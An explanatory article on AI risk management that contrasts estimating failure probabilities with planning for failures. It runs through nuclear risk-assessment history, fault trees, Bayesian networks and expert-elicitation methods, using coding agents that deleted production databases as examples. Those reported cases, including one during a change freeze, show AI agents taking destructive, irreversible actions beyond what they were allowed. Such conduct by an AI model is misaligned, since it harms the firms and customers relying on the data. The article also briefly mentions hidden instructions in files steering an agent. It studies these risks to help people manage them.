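# Planning for AI failures versus estimating their probability

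## What it means to estimate a failure and to plan for one

Planning for failure and estimating its probability are two ways of managing the risk that an AI system will fail. For example, a company might let a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs code with little supervision, change its production database, which holds the live customer records the business depends on. The company's engineers can estimate how likely the agent is to delete the database, and they can also plan what everyone will do if that happens.

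The two questions require them to do different work. To find out how likely a deletion is, they run the agent many times against a copy of the database, search the logs for commands that came close, look at what has happened at other firms and, where data are lacking, ask experienced people for a judgement. The money goes on testing and analysis. They can use the resulting probability to decide whether the agent should have write access at all, or which safeguard is worth its price. To prepare for the deletion, they find out where the backups are, how old they are, who can cancel the agent's credentials at three in the morning and how long a restore takes. The best evidence is a restore that somebody has carried out and timed, and the money goes on storage, spare systems and staff hours. An accurate estimate of the agent's error rate won't help them recover the data if the backups are unreadable.

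This has happened to real companies. On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it hit a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm's hosting company, but the volume held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds, and some rental firms could not find records for customers who had come to collect their cars. Railway later restored the data, which early reports had treated as permanently lost. Fortune (2025) had reported a similar case the previous July, when an agent from the company Replit wiped a live database during a freeze on all changes.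 Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, described another such case in July 2026, in which a newer model, Claude Opus 5, confused production with test. Backups restored only part of the data in that case.

### Failure, hazard, incident, harm and risk

A failure occurs when an AI system does not do what it is required to do, whether or not it harms anyone. An agent that tries to delete the database has failed even if it is denied permission. Harm is the resulting damage, such as injury, lost property, a breach of someone's rights, or rental staff being unable to find bookings.

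A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if conditions around it are unfavourable. PocketOS had one for some time before anything went wrong. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. An access token, a digital key for software, was stored on the user's machine and gave access to everything in the account. Railway's programming interface also carried out deletions immediately with no undo, although customers who deleted through the dashboard had 48 hours to reverse it. Another customer had already lost a volume on 13 April, and in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* a Railway employee told them that deletion through the interface was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated.

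An incident is a failure, in use or in testing, that has caused harm or come close to it. Definitions vary, so counts from different sources may not be comparable. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* limits "incident" to actual harm and classes potential dangers as "hazards". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count events that could have caused harm. PocketOS is an incident under both definitions.

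Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The EU's AI Act uses this definition, and Kang, in *Requirements and Risks II*, a lecture for software engineers at Carnegie Mellon University, writes it as likelihood times impact. With several possible outcomes the products add up:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

where p is the probability of each outcome and s its severity. The formula is convenient and a bit crude. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a million pounds has the same R as the certain loss of one pound, and a company that could not survive losing a million will not treat them alike.

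An older and looser approach divides risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? *WASH-1400*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), credits these questions to the engineers John Garrick and Stanley Kaplan (Bartel, 2016). Someone writing a contingency plan (actions, roles and resources fixed in advance for a named failure) has to know what can go wrong and what the consequences would be, but can write the plan without knowing how likely the failure is.

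Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, borrow a different breakdown from disaster research, into hazard (the source of harm), exposure (who or what it can reach) and vulnerability (how badly it would hurt them). A government can't make a volcano less likely to erupt, but it can refuse building permits nearby and draw up evacuation plans. For the coding agent, exposure is the set of databases its token opens, and vulnerability depends largely on the backups. A company can reduce both without knowing how often the agent makes mistakes.

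### Measured frequencies and judged probabilities

The p in the formula can come from a count or from a judgement, and the number looks the same either way. In the early 1970s about 55,000 Americans died on the roads each year, a measured frequency that gave each person roughly a one in 4,000 yearly chance of dying that way. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) compared this with a one in 5 billion yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident. About 50 plants of the relevant type were running, and none had ever had an accident that released significant radioactivity, so the study's team had to calculate the chance from a model of how accidents might unfold. The summary states that the risks were "estimated, rather than measured".

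The coding agent falls between these cases. A company can measure how often its agent runs a wrong command in a test environment, because that happens often enough to count, but it cannot sensibly measure how often the agent deletes the production database, because the first deletion it recorded would already be the disaster it wants to avoid. News reports describe a few deletions, but not how many agents held similar credentials and did no damage, so the company cannot calculate a rate from them. Any probability it assigns to a deletion will therefore be based partly on measurement and partly on judgement.

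### Prevention, mitigation, fallback and recovery

Prevention makes the failure less likely. A token that gave access to only one project would have helped PocketOS, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway offered such tokens but did not make the choice obvious. Mitigation limits the damage from a failure already under way. Railway has since changed its interface to delay every deletion by 48 hours, so the same wrong command would now be only a nuisance.

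A fallback is a simpler or more restricted mode that takes over when the main system fails or is unsure. Kang's example is a self-driving car that loses its lidar (a laser sensor), switches to a poorer detector and keeps a greater distance from other traffic. A company that loses its database might work from a read-only copy made the night before and take new bookings by phone. Recovery restores the system to how it was before the failure. Railway did this for PocketOS using a snapshot Railway had kept. Until then, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

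Estimation applies to more than prevention. An analyst can also estimate the chance that a backup fails to restore. A plan, however, covers only the failure it was made for. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer who had erased production data asked for the same recovery as PocketOS and was told that the two were "very different scenarios". PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole storage volume, and Railway kept snapshots to recover from that, but this customer had run a command inside the database.

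### Where the two practices come from

Nuclear engineers met the problem in the 1940s. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had a Reactor Safeguards Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. The committee had no means of working out how likely a reactor disaster was, so it asked for distance. Bartel gives its formula:

exclusion distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

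The B reactor at Hanford, a weapons site in Washington State, ran at 250,000 kilowatts, so it needed 0.01 × 500 = 5 miles. The calculation does not use a probability. The rule soon proved unworkable because the circles around Hanford's reactors extended beyond even that enormous site, and the committee looked for engineered safeguards instead.

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) sums up the approach that followed as three D's: design-basis accidents, deterministic design and defence in depth. A design-basis accident is one that the plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect the public. The designer assumes, for example, that a major coolant pipe ruptures, a control rod shoots out of the core or the plant loses outside power, and the design has to cope with each. "Deterministic" means that the safety features follow from this list of accidents and from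 deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

Engineers still considered likelihood when they chose which accidents to list. They used their judgement to classify loss of outside power as "credible" and a meteor strike as not credible. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, thought the results arbitrary. In 1967 he proposed judging the whole range of accidents by their probabilities and consequences, with a stricter limit for the largest ones because he believed the public minded one big accident more than many small ones.

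Defence in depth means placing several independent barriers of different kinds between a fault and the public, so that an accident has to get through all of them. In a reactor, emergency cooling should stop the core from melting, and a containment building should hold the radioactivity if it melts anyway. One reason for the practice, which recurs in an NRC review of its history, is to compensate for whatever a risk analysis has left out or got wrong. If the safeguards aren't really separate, one cause can disable several at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. At PocketOS, the call that deleted the database also deleted the backups the customer could see. It could not reach the disaster copies that Railway itself stores offsite.

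The deterministic approach became harder to defend in 1966, when experts realised that a molten core in the new, larger reactors might break through the containment. Alvin Weinberg of Oak Ridge National Laboratory recalled that until then, the industry could claim that even the worst accident would release nothing. Afterwards it had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable. This required probability estimates, and the AEC's earlier ones had differed so widely that its staff considered them useless.

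In 1972 the AEC brought in Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to try again. The study took about 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. The NRC, which had by then taken over regulation, published it as the Reactor Safety Study in October 1975. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The method breaks an accident into steps, such as a pipe leaking and the emergency cooling then failing to start, and gives each step a probability. It combines these probabilities using diagrams called fault trees, which trace an accident back to its causes, and event trees, which trace it forward to its outcomes.

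A review group praised the study's methods in 1978 but found that it had understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant. Design-basis analysis had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks mattered more than people assumed. The team had not foreseen the sequence at Three Mile Island, in which operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps they needed. Still, the finding about small leaks was a success for a method that many regulators had thought premature.

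After half a century of PRA, American regulators still use it alongside the list of assumed accidents. A 1995 NRC policy called for more use of PRA, in a way that "complements" the deterministic approach and supports defence in depth. In March 2026 the agency approved a new, optional route to a reactor licence. PRA is central to this route but was largely complementary under the older rules, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC's page on the new rule, *Part 53*, explains that it also drops the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to keep working with any one component broken, however unlikely the break. But the rule keeps defence in depth and a separate category for design-basis accidents, so reactor designers still have to estimate probabilities and plan for assumed accidents.

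### Why AI systems are awkward for both

Analysts can draw on failure records for a reactor's valves and pumps, but they have much less to work with for a coding agent. Classical probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) assumes that analysts can identify the ways a system fails before it does so. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes this assumption as a poor fit for large language models. These models operate in open-ended settings, their decision logic is opaque, and they can fail in ways that hide the error. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but the paper points out that there is no agreement on what that is.

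The same features make planning harder. Because inputs are open-ended, no list of failures to prepare for will be complete. Errors are also hard to spot. The request that deleted PocketOS's data carried a valid token, and Railway's interface handled it like a request from any routine deployment script, so an alarm had little to detect. Opacity makes it harder to review a failure afterwards. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". That text is a plausible continuation of the conversation, and an investigator cannot rely on it as a record of the cause.

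Model updates complicate both estimates and plans. Between the deletions of April and July 2026, the model involved changed from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5. An error rate measured on one model can't be assumed to hold for its successor, and a response rehearsed against one model's mistakes may not suit the other's. Adversaries make estimating and planning harder still. An attacker who hides instructions in a file that the agent will read can choose a route that looks unlikely from past experience, or one that the plan leaves out.

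### What the disagreement is about

Hardly anyone wants to give up either estimating failures or planning for them. Kang tells students to accept that failure is inevitable. In the same lecture, he teaches them to use fault trees as a starting point for designing safeguards, but doesn't require them to calculate the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues want both quantitative risk models and independent evaluation.

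The two approaches often give the same advice. The deletion on 13 April was a reason to raise any estimate of the probability of another, and it was also a reason to add an undo whatever the estimate, since an undo costs little. The approaches give different advice when the safeguard is expensive and the failure looks rare. Suppose the company's analysts conclude that its agent will almost certainly never delete the database, and that a fully separate backup would use up most of the safety budget. Should the company buy the backup?

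People who would let the estimate decide would not buy the separate backup. They would spend the money on guarding against something likelier, such as an agent that slowly corrupts records. No budget can cover every imaginable disaster, so somebody has to rank them, and a ranking made without explicit probabilities still relies on implicit ones, which nobody can inspect. They cite the reactor designers' preoccupation with large pipe breaks as a warning. People who would buy the backup anyway can cite Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, who objected at the time that the analysts could not be sure they had considered every way a reactor might fail and lacked adequate data on failure rates. A separate backup also protects against causes of deletion that the estimate omits because the analysts never thought of them.

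## The case for estimating how likely failures are

A company choosing between a separate backup and a guard against slow corruption needs to know roughly which loss is likelier and how much difference each purchase would make. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, argues that people who choose without numbers can't compare risks consistently, since one engineer's "serious" may be another's "moderate". She says they also tend to overlook how one failure makes another more likely, so the whole system looks safer than it is, and that verbal assessments often mix what experts know with what they fear or want. She wants analysts to estimate probabilities and losses first, and whoever is responsible to then decide how much risk to accept.

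Most safety decisions are about whether to do slightly more or slightly less, such as whether another day of testing or another million dollars would reduce the risk enough to be worth it, or whether some other safeguard already gets more money than it needs. Paté-Cornell considers this perhaps the most important use of quantitative analysis, because describing a risk with words like "high" or "low" can't settle such questions.

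Regulators can also enforce a numerical limit on how often failures occur. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) converts this to one such failure in 114,155 aircraft years. The safety frameworks of frontier AI companies instead set thresholds for what a model can do, so a company can follow its framework without knowing how much harm to expect or how much its safeguards reduce that harm.

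Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong than vague ones. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply the yearly damage from some crime by ten, and the damage doesn't change, the analysts have to find their mistake. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is consistent with almost any outcome. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that analysts can see which step in a quantified model contributes most of the uncertainty, and test that step next. It also warns that people give too much weight to figures that look precise, even when the figures are poor.

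When there are no failures to count, Paté-Cornell uses the Bayesian approach, which treats a probability as a degree of belief based on all the available evidence, including tests, engineering models, expert opinion and data about similar systems. Many parts of the first civil nuclear plants were new, so the engineers who analysed them relied on experience with the reactors in US Navy submarines.

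*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) does something similar for a warehouse where an AI-driven robot takes over picking goods. The robot has no failure history, so Perrier starts from the known spread of picking times for conventional machinery and mixes in a small probability, ε, of an extreme failure. The analyst then refits the curve as the robot's records accumulate. For a coding agent, the starting point might be how often human engineers delete things by accident, with an allowance for mistakes that no human would make. That allowance is a guess at first, and the estimate of the worst outcomes depends heavily on it.

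### Fault trees and event trees

An analyst can apply the diagrams from Rasmussen's reactor study to the coding agent too. A fault tree starts from the outcome to avoid, called the top event, which here is the permanent loss of the production database. This could happen if the agent issues a destructive command, the filter that checks its commands misses it, and the backups are unusable. All three have to happen, so the analyst joins them with an AND gate. A storage fault at the hosting company could also destroy the live data while the backups are unusable. Either route is enough, so an OR gate joins the two.

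The smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event are called minimal cut sets. There are two here:

- destructive command, missed by the filter, backups unusable
- storage fault, backups unusable

Unusable backups appear in both, so the company has a reason to check its backups before it has estimated anything.

With probabilities attached, an AND gate multiplies them:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

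For an OR gate with two independent causes, the formula is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two causes with a 10% chance each therefore give 19%. The answer is slightly below 20% because both can happen at once.

In an event tree, the analyst starts with a first event and splits the path at each safeguard, according to whether it works. Suppose the agent carries out 10,000 tasks a week and issues a destructive command in 1 of every 20,000 tasks. The filter misses 1 destructive command in 10, and the backups are unusable 1 time in 50. These are invented figures, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Over a year:

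10,000 × 52 = 520,000 tasks

520,000 ÷ 20,000 = 26 destructive commands

26 × 1/10 = 2.6 commands past the filter

2.6 × 1/50 = 0.052 unrecoverable losses

Every destructive command ends in one of three ways:

| Outcome | Expected number a year |
|---|---|
| Filter blocks the command | 23.4 |
| Command gets through, company restores the data | 2.548 |
| Command gets through, backups unusable | 0.052 |
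| Total | 26 |

A rate of 0.052 losses a year averages about one loss every 19 years, but a loss could come in any year, including the first. If losses arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is about 5% in any given year (1 − e^(−0.052)) and about 23% over five years (1 − e^(−0.26)).

The method is practical because the company can measure each of the three parts, even though it can't measure the combined failure directly. At 10,000 tasks a week, the agent would issue a destructive command about once every two weeks, so the company can count these commands. Engineers can feed known bad commands to the filter in a test environment and count the misses, and they can try to restore backups and count the failures.

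The multiplication only works if each figure holds in the situation that the earlier steps have created. Paté-Cornell gives the rule as

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

So the 1 in 50 must be the chance that the backups are unusable after a deletion has got past the filter. At PocketOS, one call deleted both the volume and the customer's visible backups, so an estimate of that chance from routine restore tests would have been far too low.

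### From a loss rate to a decision

Halving any one of the three failure rates halves the losses, to 0.026 a year, so halving the filter's failure rate prevents as many losses as halving the backups'. But a filter that misses 1 command in 20 also halves the number of times the company has to restore its database, from 2.6 a year to 1.3, which better backups would not do. If the two improvements cost the same, the company should improve the filter.

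Setting a budget also requires an estimate of what a failure would cost. If an unrecoverable loss would cost £1 million, another invented figure, the expected loss is 0.052 × £1 million = £52,000 a year. A separate backup that removed nearly all of this risk would be worth buying at £20,000 a year but not at £200,000.

Paté-Cornell warns against stopping at the expected loss. Suppose the whole company is worth £1.2 million, so that losing £1 million would almost finish it. Decision analysts represent the owners' aversion to such a loss with a utility function, a formula for how much each outcome matters to the person deciding. One common choice is the logarithm of the wealth that remains. The most the owners should pay each year to remove the risk is then the x that solves

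ln(1.2 − x) = 0.95 × ln(1.2) + 0.05 × ln(0.2)

where the amounts are in millions of pounds and 0.05 is the chance of a loss in a year. The answer is about £103,000, roughly twice the expected loss. A backup at £80,000 a year looks like a waste on the first calculation, but on the second it is a sensible purchase. The estimate of the failure is the same in both, and only the owners' attitude to risk differs. People who decide by numbers may therefore end up buying the expensive safeguard against a rare disaster after all.

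Paté-Cornell also insists that analysts include rare disasters in their calculations. After an accident, people sometimes defend themselves by saying it was too unlikely to consider. She thinks anyone who ignores a rare but grave event should at least say so explicitly. She counts preparing a response as part of risk analysis, so her case for estimating probabilities is compatible with contingency planning.

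### Bayesian networks

Trees are awkward to use when one condition affects several branches, or when new evidence arrives after the analyst has drawn them. A Bayesian network handles both cases better. It is a diagram in which each node stands for an event or condition, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. Each node has a table of those probabilities.

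In the company's network, one arrow might run from "backups unusable" to "database lost" and another from "backups unusable" to "restore test fails". Suppose sound backups always pass the test, but unusable ones also pass 1 time in 5, because the test restores only part of the data. If last night's test passed, Bayes' rule gives

P(unusable given a pass) = (0.02 × 0.2) ÷ (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.004

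The chance that the backups are unusable has fallen from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 250, and the estimated loss rate from 0.052 to about 0.011 a year. Both fell because the company knows more about the backups, not because the backups have improved. That knowledge goes out of date as soon as something changes the backups.

If one cause can affect several steps, the analyst gives those steps a shared parent node. The analyst can also add nodes for decisions and for the value of each outcome, which turns the network into what Paté-Cornell calls an influence diagram. A computer can then use the diagram to find the best choice.

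Large networks are hard to fill in. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no parents needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues list the computing effort and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated figures from experts among the method's limits. The arrows are assumptions too, and Touzet and colleagues point out that analysts may struggle to check them.

### How SaferAI builds a risk model

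The company could count most of what it needed. Murray, Barrett and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, developed their method for harder cases, such as criminals using a general-purpose AI model, where analysts have little to count. They calculate the yearly harm from one type of misuse as

number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

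and they get there in six steps.

They begin by choosing scenarios. For cyber attacks, their lists of actors, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, so they keep only those that are plausible, have precedents and could be affected by AI. They admit that this favours familiar kinds of attack, but defend the choice because the models cover only the next 12 months.

Next they divide each scenario into steps, because experts find narrow questions easier to answer. But with smaller steps, two experts may imagine different versions of the same step, and the product of their answers may then not correspond to any attack that could really happen.

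The third step is to estimate a baseline, the level of risk without AI, which the team takes mostly from historical rates and incident reports. An outside expert reviews it. To test whether one such reviewer was really checking, the team secretly falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities he was given, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. The test was clever, but it covered only one reviewer.

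The fourth step requires an indicator, something measurable about an AI model that bears on the risk. The indicators are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, because these are cheap to run and work for any model. A benchmark is useful only if the best models can't yet complete it, because otherwise it won't distinguish between them.

In the fifth step, experts relate benchmark performance to success in a real attack. The team asks each expert to imagine a model for which a given task is the hardest it can reliably solve, meaning more than 9 times out of 10. The expert then estimates how likely a group with full access to that model would be to complete a particular step of the attack. The experts do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. They follow a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which they answer alone, discuss their answers,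 and revise them alone before the team combines the results. Each answer includes a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so the team also experiments with using language models in place of experts.

In the last step they turn the answers into curves and combine them. For a probability they fit a Beta distribution, a curve that stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For a quantity such as cost they use a related curve, the PERT distribution, whose mean is

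μ = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose the coding company's experts think that losing the database would most likely cost £1 million, but might cost as little as £0.2 million or as much as £6 million. The mean is (0.2 + 4 + 6) ÷ 6 = £1.7 million. The expected loss is then about £88,000 a year, against £52,000 for a company that used only the best guess.

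The team combines the curves by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's curves, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. In the database example, one draw might give a filter that misses 7% of commands and backups that are unusable 3% of the time, so 26 × 0.07 × 0.03 = 0.055 losses a year. The next might give 15% and 5%, or 0.195 losses a year. The results show the analyst the plausible range of losses. All the values in a draw come from the same expert because someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others.

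Murray and colleagues acknowledge what they left out. Their curves show uncertainty about the average, not the full variation in outcomes, so they probably understate the risk where a few enormous losses dominate. In the model, the number of attackers doesn't rise when attacks become more likely to succeed, although in reality it might. For simplicity, the team also set to zero the "leak" term, which a Bayesian network can use to represent the probability of causes missing from the model. Including it would partly answer Hanauer's objection about accidents that the analysts had not thought of.

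### Nine models of AI-enabled cyber attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, from fraud by amateurs to espionage by states, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). For each scenario, they estimated the yearly economic damage at three levels of AI help: none, the best models of October 2025, and a hypothetical model able to solve every task in the two benchmarks they used. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine agreed to take part, and those nine worked on a single scenario. To compare all nine scenarios, the team relied on a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts, and a human expert checked its figures for implausible values.

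Expected damage was higher with 2025 AI than without it in seven of the nine scenarios, and the estimates rose again with the imagined stronger model. AI did not consistently favour either weak or skilled attackers, and none of the formula's four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

In the other two scenarios the expected damage fell. The simulated experts said this was because the AI tools of the time would hinder capable attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than in the baseline, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean, as the £6 million figure in the database example suggests. Part of the fall therefore comes from how the language model answers questions and is not evidence of lower risk.

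The human experts and the experts simulated by a language model shared only one scenario. Their probabilities for it were within 6% of each other on average and never more than 15% apart. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. Because these differences compound, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human estimates had flaws too. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, which they had apparently ignored, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

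Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, which is a large concession because better decisions are the main reason for wanting numbers. They hope instead that published figures will help experts find out exactly where they disagree, and the study's figures do. The two groups largely agree about how often a step would succeed, but disagree about how many people would try and how much damage they would do. They could have debated in words for a long time without noticing this. The estimates are good enough for choosing what to study next, but not for deciding whether to release a model.

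### Bands instead of exact probabilities

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues also want to quantify AI risk, but they think exact probabilities are the wrong aim for events with little or no history. Their framework, PRA for AI, uses broad probability bands, such as one for each power of ten.

PRA for AI also changes where the analysis begins. An engineer assessing a power grid can divide it into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates. A neural network isn't as easy to divide, so assessors start from "aspects" of the system, including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. The coding agent's write access is an affordance. Assessors consider the harm a system could do by being very good at something as well as by being bad at it.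 They trace pathways forward from an aspect to a harm in society, and backward from the harm to the aspects that would make it possible.

For each pathway they choose a severity band and a likelihood band, and write down their evidence and assumptions. As Touzet and colleagues describe it, there are six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and likelihood levels numbered 0 to 8. A matrix combines the two into one of ten risk levels, and a workbook collects the results in a report card. For misuse, the suggested calculation is

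P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

This has far fewer steps than a SaferAI model, so assessors can cover more risks with the same effort, but they learn less about where in the chain to intervene.

Bands make it harder to be badly wrong. If one band ran from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 a year, the company's 0.052 would fall inside it, and so would a true figure half or nearly twice as large. But the better filter, which cuts losses to 0.026, would leave the company in the same band, so its managers would see no improvement on the report card for the money they had spent. Bands work well for sorting many poorly understood dangers by rough size, but to choose between two filters, the company needs the finer calculation, and it has the data for one.

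### Firm guarantees for the worst events

Touzet and colleagues studied risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five industries combine probabilities with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely the event. An airliner has to be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, even if its maker can show that engines rarely fail. Banks calculate a figure called value at risk. If it is $1 million a day at the 95% level, the bank expects to lose no more than that on 95% of days, but the figure doesn't measure how much it could lose on the other 5%. Regulators therefore also make banks show that they would survive a specified severe recession or market crash.

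The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, uses measurements and tests to certify that a hull will stay watertight. It does not accept probabilistic assessments for this purpose because nobody can verify them. But submarine safety analysts have used probabilities for new technology with no track record, such as lithium-ion batteries.

Touzet and colleagues propose the same division for advanced AI. Developers would estimate probabilities across the broad range of risks, but would have to give firm guarantees against events so severe that, they say, the probability "must" be zero. No engineer could meet that standard if it is taken literally, because a reactor that survives the pipe rupture its designers assumed can still melt down in some other way. On a more modest reading, developers must show that the system withstands a named event and may not argue instead that the event is improbable.

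Even this isn't possible for frontier models yet, because their developers can't prove that a model will stay within a given limit. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge the gap and call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved. Until that research succeeds, half of their compromise can't be applied to frontier models, where the stakes are highest.

The company with the coding agent is in a better position because its guarantee doesn't have to come from the model. It can give the agent a credential without permission to delete the database, and keep a copy of the data where none of the agent's credentials work. How often the agent tries to delete the database then matters much less. The company can reserve its estimates for failures that are harder to block, such as an agent gradually introducing errors into customer records it has permission to edit.

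## The case for planning as if failure will happen

Safeguards like a separate copy of the database appeal to people who would prepare for failure without waiting for an estimate of its probability. They offer three independent arguments. Some think nobody can reliably estimate the probability of certain kinds of failure. Some worry that people relax once they hear a low estimate. Others point out that one safeguard often covers many failures, including some that nobody foresaw.

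Much of the vocabulary comes from the political scientist Wildavsky, whose *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) with resilience (coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them). He thinks resilience is usually better. He had already sketched the argument in *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that far more disasters could happen than do, so a society that tries to prevent them all uses up resources it will need when something unexpected happens. He preferred to guard against "only the most likely or most dangerous" and deal with the rest as they came. For energy, this meant keeping several sources of power, so that trouble with one would leave the others available.

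Wildavsky's argument is hard to use in support of a long list of contingency plans, since a plan for one named disaster is itself a form of anticipation. He wanted spare capacity that people could put to any use.

According to the sociologist James Short's review of the book, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), he still prefers prevention when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Withdrawing the agent's permission to delete the database meets both conditions. The company can't predict every way an agent might damage customer records, so there it would do better to log all changes and be able to reverse any of them. Short objects that the people who take a risk are often not the ones who suffer from it. A software firm may learn from losing its data, if it survives the loss, but the lesson does little for a customer who arrives to collect a hire car and finds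 no booking.

### Accidents that safeguards do not prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow went further in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that accidents are unavoidable in some systems, however many safety devices engineers add. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody foresaw, which he calls interactive complexity, and trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in, which he calls tight coupling. The deletion at PocketOS involved some of both, because test and live systems were unexpectedly linked and there were only nine seconds to step in.

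He calls such accidents "normal" because they belong to the nature of the system, and he accepts that they may be rare. A company therefore can't conclude from his argument that an accident is likely this year, even if one is bound to happen eventually. The rate calculated earlier, 0.052 unrecoverable losses a year, gives the company about a 5% chance of a loss this year and a 93% chance of at least one over 50 years. A hosting firm with 1,000 such customers would expect 52 losses a year, so it should treat a lost database as routine, even though each customer can reasonably call it unlikely.

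Perrow also warns that safeguards add complexity and so can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. The warning applies to recovery as much as to prevention. A script that restores the database automatically needs permission to overwrite the live data, so a mistake in the script could destroy the records it was meant to save. Railway's 48-hour wait before a deletion takes effect is a better safeguard, because it loosens the coupling between a mistaken command and the loss of data, and adds little that could go wrong.

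### Failures without a usable probability

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks probabilities are especially misleading for software and design errors. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes a US Air Force system with a relief valve to release excess pressure and a second valve as a backup. An operator sent the command to open the first valve. The indicator lights showed it as open, so the operator didn't open the backup, and there was an explosion. The first valve had stayed shut, but the designers had wired the lights to come on whenever power reached it.

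An extensive probabilistic risk assessment had correctly found that the two valves were unlikely to fail together, but the analysts had not considered the wiring. Leveson says nobody could have put a probability on that mistake, and anyone who noticed it should have corrected it instead of estimating it. The company's filter could have a similar flaw. Suppose engineers test it on thousands of database commands and find it misses 1 in 10. If the filter never sees requests that the agent sends directly to the hosting company, as PocketOS's agent did, the 1-in-10 figure is accurate for the commands tested but doesn't measure the risk from those direct requests.

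She also objects when analysts multiply small probabilities as if the events were independent. At the time of the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, the pesticide plant's vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts and refrigeration unit were all out of operation. If each had been down one day in ten, independently of the others, all four would have been down together on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. But she traces the outages to engineering and management decisions with common causes. A single round of cost-cutting, for example, can shut down all four for months.

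*Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* compares official risk assessments with the results of Leveson's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions without assigning probabilities. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of flight information on the pilots' displays as catastrophic but improbable, because the hardware had backups and the developers had followed a rigorous process. Backup hardware doesn't help if its software has the same design error. Leveson's team found realistic scenarios that could lead to this failure and to the others that the assessors had dismissed as improbable. In another project, a naval vessel went into service based on its official assessment and collided with a nuclear submarine within two months. The cause sounded like a scenario that STPA had identified.

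She calls this evidence anecdotal, and she invented STPA, the method it favors. She does not report how many of the other STPA scenarios never happened, so it's hard to tell whether the method identifies real dangers or mostly produces long lists.

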